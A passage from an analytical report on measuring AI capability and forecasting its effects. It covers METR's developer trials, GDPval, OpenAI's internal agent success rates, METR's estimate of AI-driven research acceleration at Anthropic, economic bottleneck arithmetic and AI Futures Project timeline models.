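METR's best-known study of real work tested AI as an assistant to 16 experienced open-source developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

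The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. At that time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon on METR's chart, at about an hour.

These two results are compatible. METR times people who are new to a project, while the developers in the trial knew their code extremely well and needed little help. The trial also measured how fast people worked with AI tools, which depends on how they wrote their requests and how long they spent checking the answers. The trial is better evidence about the limits of benchmarks than about current AI, since the models it used are now more than a year and a half old.

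METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. In its February 2026 follow-up, developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with no time saved.

METR thinks these estimates are probably too low because of which developers and tasks ended up in the study. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers held back some tasks because they expected AI to speed them up and did not want to risk having to do them by hand. The remaining tasks were ones where AI was less useful.

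Many developers had also started to run several agents at once, so time per task was no longer a good measure. Suppose a developer finishes a task in 40 minutes by hand. With three agents working on separate tasks, each task takes 60 minutes, but the developer completes three tasks an hour instead of one and a half.

### Professional deliverables and freelance projects

Two newer tests use tasks that people do for a living. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's result with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

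When GDPval came out in September 2025, experts judged the best model's work, from Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

By contrast, AI agents failed nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected 240 real projects from freelancers, each with the client's brief, the files and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met that standard on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Claude Opus 4.5 later met it on nine (3.75%).

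Both tests compare AI with paid professionals, and they ran within months of each other. Much of the difference in their results comes from the tasks. GDPval consists mostly of documents, spreadsheets and slides, and each task states what the professional should deliver. The Remote Labor Index has many projects in architecture, animation, audio and game design, which require using specialized software and checking how the result looks or sounds. Its projects are also longer on average, so there are more chances to make an error that ruins the result.

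GDPval comes closer than most benchmarks to a sample of real work, because its designers started from occupations. But a score of 83% doesn't mean that a model can do 83% of a job, because a person had already picked out the task and gathered the files, and the model had one attempt, with no client to answer its questions or change the brief. The low scores on the Remote Labor Index come from 2025 agents, before the large gains that models made on agentic tests in 2026, so they don't show how many of these projects an agent could complete today.

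### Success rates inside OpenAI

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI reported how often AI agents succeeded at tasks that its own researchers gave them in the course of their work. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These rates are estimates from records of everyday use, based on a method OpenAI described in its September report. An "agentic classifier", an AI system that can investigate a work session, judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need to do them. It excludes sessions whose outcome the classifier can't determine, and its September trend chart also leaves out points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

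Excluding unclear outcomes biases even this measure of real work toward tasks that are easy to check. The classifier can also be wrong. As TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* points out, assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

Agents sometimes succeed with human help. In the September data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November figures are for tasks that agents complete on their own.

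Success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's breakdown includes the figures below, two of which come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
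| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Benchmark scores have risen most in programming, yet the two lowest rates are for engineering tasks. This may be because the code for these tasks has to work inside a large private system, whereas a benchmark task comes with everything needed to solve it.

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks its researchers delegate, since agents succeed at some kinds of task more often than others. In a simplified example, researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents always succeed 79% of the time, and inference code, where they always succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 20% of the tasks in March to 40% by October, the overall success rate rises from 36% (0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25%) to 47%, even though the agents haven't improved at either kind of task.

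The success rate could also understate progress. OpenAI found that researchers gave agents more high-level and long-running work as the agents improved. Grouping tasks by length corrects for part of this, but a four-hour task in October could still be harder than a four-hour task in March. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could save a fixed set of its researchers' requests and rerun them with every new model.

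### Naam's comparison of real work with the charts

In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam used these data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress badly overstate what AI can do. In his essay *The Real World vs the Graphs* (also titled *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*), he estimates that the 80% time horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The 80% horizons he infers from benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which works out to about nine hours and six hours.

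METR has not published usable horizons for the newest models, so Naam estimates them from the ECI, using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points. That rule may not hold for models stronger than those METR has tested, but an error in the conversion can't explain most of the gap. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR did test, at four hours, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google. The agents at OpenAI in October were probably stronger than Mythos Preview, so a direct comparison would probably show a wider gap.

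OpenAI's estimated task lengths may assume a researcher who already knows the code, whereas METR times newcomers. If specialists are ten times faster than newcomers, the most Naam allows for, the 33-fold gap shrinks to 3.3-fold and the 41-fold gap to 4.1-fold. If they are three times faster, the gaps shrink to 11-fold and 14-fold.

If the gap comes mostly from expertise, the agents may be as able as METR's chart suggests but save an expert far less time than the chart seems to imply. Nobody has measured the correction factor for OpenAI's tasks, and the task lengths are also estimates, so the size of the remaining gap is very uncertain.

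**Ambiguous and impossible tasks.** Researchers sometimes give an agent an unclear request or a problem with no solution, and the agent's tools sometimes break. Naam raised OpenAI's reported success rates to allow for this. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

An 80% horizon is very sensitive to such failures. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible at every length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones (0.80 ÷ 0.85). The log-odds of 94% are 2.77, twice the log-odds of 80%. If success falls by 0.6 log-odds with each doubling of length, as in the earlier example, the measured 80% horizon will be about a fifth as long as it would be without the impossible tasks. The result therefore depends heavily on how many tasks Naam treats as impossible.

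It is also debatable how much of this failure the adjustment should remove. The agent isn't at fault for failing an impossible task, but unclear requests are a normal part of most jobs, and a good colleague would ask for clarification. Adjusting for unclear requests gives a fairer estimate of the model's technical skill, but it hides one of the main differences between tests and work.

Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He has data on Google for only one period, which is too little to show a trend.

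OpenAI's success rates seem to be evidence against his view, since they doubled or nearly tripled in seven months. A rough calculation shows how his view and these results can both be true. It uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two groups' ranges, as the task lengths, and fits METR's type of curve through the two success rates for each month.

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
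| Fall in log-odds per doubling of length | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from the 3.6 months in METR's latest data. The 80% horizon grew more slowly, at a rate that would double it in about 19 months. The curve of success rate against task length became flatter because agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. If some failures, such as those caused by broken tools, have nothing to do with task length, they would hold back the 80% horizon in particular.

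The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would barely change. Naam adjusted the success rates and the calculation above does not, so its match with his 16 minutes is partly luck.

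OpenAI's data contradict the claim that AI is making little progress on real research tasks. They do support Naam's claim that AI performs worse on real work than on tests, because even a 50% horizon of about two hours is far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview. His claim that this gap is growing is well supported only for highly reliable work, and changes in what researchers delegate could widen or narrow the measured gap.

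### Tasks that require judgment

OpenAI's tasks had outcomes that a classifier could determine, but other work has no clear test of success. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), when progress was easy to verify, as in optimizing code or finding security flaws, agents at AI companies completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse on problems that require strategic judgment, stealth or a sense of what an adversary will do.

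Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind in METR's November 2026 update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

The results of the design task are harder to interpret. According to Newsroom America, which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the AI-written designs useful. The same article reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful to METR, or if the rating describes a model's general level rather than individual designs. Either way, the models had improved in a year but had not produced an evaluation that METR's staff wanted.

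Philosophical arguments are hard to score because the only answer key is people's opinions. Before Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks, one of which used a set of rated conceptual arguments. A model that notices a flaw the raters missed will lose points. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of inability than a failed unit test, particularly if the raters often disagree.

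Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. Forecasters therefore have the best data on the kind of work where AI is strongest. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR similarly warned that Anthropic's internal capability index, which covers easily verified tasks, might exaggerate the real improvement.

OpenAI's researchers told the company that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, iXBT reports. Some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with important insights. These accounts offer some evidence from practice, but they are recollections by people with a stake in the answer. One researcher believed he was better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention but was not at all sure this would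 last.

### Mathematics outside tests

In mathematics, results outside tests have followed the rise in scores. A month after GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). According to TNW, the manuscripts include a proof of one special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

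More followed in November. In the weekly newsletter *AI #196*, thezvi reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic had also announced a proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. This problem is related to the question of whether P equals NP, but the proof doesn't settle that question. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez mentions an 87-year-old problem that AI helped resolve.

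Many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks every logical step. OpenAI warns that the results without such a proof could contain errors, so mathematicians still need to review those in the usual way.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also in Lean. Its first version had 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. No one could read the original in full, but no one needs to, because anyone with the file and enough computing power can rerun the check. A person does have to confirm that the final theorem really is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions, but that is far less work than refereeing the whole argument.

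thezvi gives the length of the proof but doesn't name anyone outside Anthropic who has checked it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reacted to the recent run of proofs with amazement, which shows how seriously an expert takes the news but is not a verification. For now, the Riemann and VP results are best described as proofs that Anthropic has announced.

If the proofs hold up, they are stronger evidence of ability than any score on FrontierMath. Nobody could have leaked the answer to an open problem, and no benchmark designer chose it to suit current models. Undisclosed failures don't weaken this evidence either, since one correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis is remarkable however many attempts came before it. But outsiders can't turn the count of 722 manuscripts into a success rate without knowing how many problems the model tried.

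Mathematics is also the field where work most resembles a test. An open problem has a precise statement, and a machine can check a finished proof, so success in mathematics is much stronger evidence that AI can do other verifiable tasks than that it can do the judgment tasks on which the models METR tested did poorly. People had also chosen the questions, since mathematicians had known for more than a century that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, and the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced VP and VNP in 1979.

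## Whether measured capability transforms research and the economy

Even if AI can do real work as well as its scores suggest, the argument still needs its fifth premise, that AI with this ability would transform research or the economy. This could happen if businesses, hospitals and governments used AI so widely that it changed how most work gets done. It could also happen if a few AI companies used it to build better AI much faster, and the resulting systems had the large effects.

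Slow adoption is a serious objection to the first route and a much weaker one to the second. A hospital has to check that a new tool is safe, connect it to patient records, retrain its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. An AI company already has the model, computers and engineers, so it can start using the model on its own code right away.

According to iXBT, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at customer prices in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. Among American firms overall, the share using AI rose only from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census data in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

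Slow adoption would still limit the research route, because a company that built a far better model would have to get it into the same hospitals. But the company could make years' worth of progress before most of the economy had adapted to the previous model.

### Why faster tasks may not speed up the whole

Research combines many kinds of work, and AI speeds up some of them far more than others. If AI makes a share of the work faster by some factor and leaves the rest unchanged, then

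total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − share) + share ÷ factor)

If AI makes 80% of the work in a job ten times faster, that part takes 8% of the job's original time, and the rest still takes 20%. The whole job then takes 28% as long as before, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would be only five times faster.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | That share becomes 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
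|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

The work left to humans can limit the total speed-up for a long time and then quite suddenly stop mattering. If AI does its share of the work instantly, raising that share from 95% to 99% increases the total speed-up from 20 times to 100 times.

The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but people usually do more of whatever has become easier. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how a researcher at Anthropic described colleagues who used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. But running more experiments takes more computing power.

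Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that allows for this:

rate of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labor includes people and AI, and research compute is the computing power used to run experiments. If labor doubles and compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If both double, it becomes twice as fast.

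This helps interpret the very large gains that AI companies' staff report. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. By Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold increase in labor with unchanged compute would make progress 3.9 times faster. METR, which treats the polls as very loose evidence, estimates that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast, which by the same formula would take only 3.5 times as much labor. The staff may therefore be overestimating their gains, or the formula may understate the bottlenecks.

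Counts of output can also overstate progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments because research has many potential bottlenecks.

OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, a speed-up of roughly 1.3-fold would offset the loss of 40% of labor, and one of roughly 1.2-fold would offset the loss of 30% of compute. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest a benefit much closer to METR's lower estimates than to a factor of 12.

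### METR's study at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the research route is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

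The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR team concluded from this and other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

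The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis change the result at least as much.

| Analysis | Recent growth compared with earlier growth |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Different assumptions about the spread of task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

According to Brinsa, most of the alternatives in the second row fit the data about equally well. To explain the third row, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

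The rise could also include a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits a large jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump raises every later score by the same amount, while a steeper trend adds more each year. METR's data on newer unreleased models make a lasting speedup more plausible than a jump alone, and dprkay's version also includes a lasting speedup, though a smaller one.

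METR gives several reasons why its estimate might overstate the acceleration. The index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20% higher than the rate measured in that period, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. Naam similarly argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leading models. That source of acceleration ends once a company reaches the frontier.

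METR also gives reasons it might understate the acceleration. Some growth rates have risen further in recent months, growth in AECI has sometimes lagged behind growth in effects outside tests, and the benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that it had seen measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but not what they showed. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

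Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Anthropic's earlier public account was more cautious than its private one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment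 that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase has to be plausibly due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concludes that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had crossed an early warning threshold, although it agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

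However, METR compared recent growth with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If the period METR used was a slow one for Anthropic, the policy's baseline could be higher, and doubling it would be harder.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic as of October 2026, but stresses that this is very uncertain. If progress has gone from one unit a year to two, this estimate means AI added 0.8 units and other causes added 0.2. METR thinks those other causes played a large role in late 2025. One employee named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

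METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli accepts that AI played a large role but argues that METR's estimate leaves out the compute used for research, which is separate from the compute used to train the final model. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, their company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to run the tests. Tadepalli calculates that counting this compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

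Greenblatt's formula shows roughly how that can happen. Suppose METR's 80% is the combined effect of AI labor and the compute that Anthropic bought to match it, and that both grew by the same factor. Splitting the 80% in proportion to the formula's exponents gives 44% to AI labor and 36% to compute.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the compute nor the productivity gain, and METR's higher figure is reasonable. For a forecast, the separate figures are more useful, because agents can take on more work as soon as they improve, while chips and power supplies take longer to expand. If the acceleration needs both better agents and more compute, a shortage of chips could slow it even while the agents keep improving.

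According to Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also conclude that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and that AI's contribution remains an open question.

OpenAI's data show a much smaller change than a doubling. On its internal version of the ECI, frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than Epoch AI's public estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's models also score higher on the company's version than on the original, which accounts for some of the difference in rates only if that gap has grown.

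Anthropic's rate cannot be compared directly with these two. dprkay reads a recent trend of about 29 points a year from METR's chart, but *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, notes that Anthropic's index uses internal as well as public benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI. Comparing Anthropic's models with each other is safer, but it still depends on the assumptions in METR's analysis.

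OpenAI has also published a non-benchmark measure of how well its models predict unseen text. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that these predictions improved much faster in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. The faster improvement suggests that progress in the first stage of training really did speed up at OpenAI, but OpenAI credits AI with a smaller role than METR does at Anthropic.

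### Whether the loop sustains itself

If AI made research permanently twice as fast and did nothing more, ten years of progress would take five. Progress could speed up much more if each improvement in AI also made the next one come faster. Whether this feedback loop has such a large effect depends on how quickly research gets harder, since researchers tend to find the easier improvements first.

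Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes 12 months. The table shows how long the next three take under different assumptions.

| Each doubling makes research | The next doubling needs | Time for doublings 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times faster | 1.2 times as much research | 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months |
| 1.2 times faster | 1.2 times as much research | 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 1.2 times faster | 1.5 times as much research | 15, 18.8 and 23.4 months |

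In the top row, progress accelerates without outside help. In the bottom row, the loop still adds to progress but fades unless people supply more researchers or chips. A company could measure a twofold speed-up today in any of these cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to know whether the speed-up is growing after accounting for rising inputs.

Whether the loop speeds up also depends on compute. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labor alone makes progress 1.46 times faster. If the next doubling of ability required 1.6 times as much research, the loop would slow down if compute stayed fixed and speed up if compute doubled along with labor.

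METR found no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, whether from algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. It also saw no strong diminishing returns. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current assessment. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't check the evidence that matters most for this question.

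Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year, but it requires something like the top row to hold throughout. METR reports that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people and cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers there described "signs of life" that this could change soon.

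OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects such a change could be abrupt. After OpenAI upgraded a model that it had given open mathematics problems, the model began producing answers to long-standing questions one after another. He thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pre-training could follow as soon as 2027, because researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. But testing an idea for training a large model may require an expensive experiment, whereas mathematicians can check a proof without running one.

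### How fast the economy absorbs AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, the adoption of those products, and the reorganization of work around them. A better model directly speeds up only the invention of new methods. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they also redesigned their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades as well, especially where errors are dangerous and firms need experience before they can trust a system.

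Critics doubt that the comparison holds. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that people have started using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to reorganize. A capable agent might also do some of the adaptation itself, such as connecting a company's old software to new systems. These replies apply better to office work than to factories or power grids. The comparison is even weaker for research, where a few companies could make rapid progress while everyone else was still reorganizing.

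People can expect slow economic change without doubting AI's abilities. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say that an explosion in capabilities is already under way. They still consider annual growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. AI insiders often predict double-digit growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested 10% to 15%, although Anthropic's economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.

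The bottleneck formula gives one reason for such caution. If AI made 20% of the economy's work ten times as productive and left the rest unchanged, total output would rise by about 22%. Spread over ten years, that gain would add two percentage points to annual growth, raising it from 2% to 4%. An economy growing at 4.5% a year doubles in about 16 years, compared with 35 years at 2% and seven at 10%. Whether 4.5% would count as transformative depends on how one reads Karnofsky's definition.

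Software, where AI is strongest, already shows the pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). By the same formula, making coding 2.8 times faster would speed up releases by 30% if coding made up about 36% of the work. The lack of extra downloads suggests another limit, which is that programmers can write more software than users have time or reason to try.

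Large companies report a similar gap between use and results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

But profit is an imperfect measure of economic change. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs with the same tool, competition can force them all to lower their prices, so customers gain while profits stay the same. The flat profit figure is better evidence that firms have not yet used AI to gain an advantage over their rivals than that AI has had no effect.

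### Revenue as evidence of faster change

AI companies' sales give a more optimistic picture. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a 2026 essay, reports that revenue at the frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 that the essay covers. The essay also suggests that the price of computing power may be rising, as one would expect if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips.

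Rapid revenue growth is evidence that AI is improving at more than tests, because training a model on leaked answers cannot raise revenue and customers can stop paying for a tool that fails at their work. The growth also shows that some customers adopt AI much faster than the survey averages suggest.

If such growth continued for long, it would transform the economy. If an industry with $10 billion in revenue grew eightfold every year, it would reach about $5 trillion after three years, roughly a sixth of the current American economy. To keep growing at that pace, AI companies would soon have to sell to the slower parts of the economy, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades.

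Revenue is also only an indirect measure of what customers gain. A firm may pay for agents during a trial that never improves its products, and start-ups may pay with investors' money, but a user may also gain far more from a cheap subscription than it costs. According to the essay that reports the revenue figures, AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. A few months afterwards, METR's study found a larger effect, using Anthropic's data on later and more capable internal models.

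## How forecasters turn curves into dates, and how they have fared

Forecasting a date from METR's line requires a reason to think that a particular task length marks a milestone, and a view on whether the line will stay straight. The AI Futures Project has a model that supplies both, and the group updated its forecasts three times in 2026, so its assumptions and mistakes are easy to follow. The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from April 2025 that describes how AI companies might automate coding, then AI research, and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027.

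### From METR's trend to an automated coder

The model first predicts when an Automated Coder will arrive. The group defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains the version from December 2025, which works roughly like this:

1. Estimate how fast METR's time horizon is doubling now.
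2. Choose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
3. Decide whether later doublings will be easier than earlier ones.
4. Convert the required horizon into effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
5. Project effective compute from the growth of chips and research staff, plus the help that AI gives to research.
6. Run many simulations with different inputs to get a range of dates.

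Only the first step and parts of the fifth rest on measurements. Nobody has observed an Automated Coder, so the required horizon is a guess, and the third step depends on an argument about what very long tasks are like. The group says many of its inputs are intuitive guesses, and readers can change them on its website.

Forecasters can also allow for the gap between tests and real work by raising the required horizon. Someone who thinks that horizons on messy projects are a tenth as long as on tests can require a test horizon ten times as long. The group's original 2025 model had a second method that treated the gap separately. It predicted when AI would saturate RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and then added time to get from there to real tasks at an AI company.

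### How far the date moves

A simplified version of the model shows how much the guesses matter. Suppose the 80% horizon was four hours in April 2026 (Naam's figure for Claude Mythos Preview) and doubles at a constant rate, and that a work-year is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Required 80% horizon | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | February 2031 |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | May 2030 |
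| 4 months | 3 years | October 2029 |
| 4 months | 1 year | April 2029 |
| 4 months | 10 years (1 year, with a tenfold gap) | May 2030 |
| 4 months | 80 hours | September 2027 |

The first and fourth rows use inputs from Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, before and after he revised them in April 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he shortened the doubling time because of new METR data and cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simplified version, the new doubling time alone brings the date forward by 16 months, the new horizon alone by nine, and both together by 22.

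The last row comes from an argument Ajeya Cotra makes in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). She points out that people can't usefully split an hour of debugging among several programmers, but they nearly always split a year-long project into smaller pieces. If that holds for AI, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. But if the argument is even partly right, a required horizon of one year is too long.

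The table assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If instead the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one year after 24 months instead of 36 and becomes infinite after 40. Requiring a three-year horizon instead of a one-year horizon would then add less than three months. Past data barely constrain the assumption about doubling times, but changing it moves the date by a year and makes the choice of required horizon less important.

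### Speed-ups and revenue as alternatives

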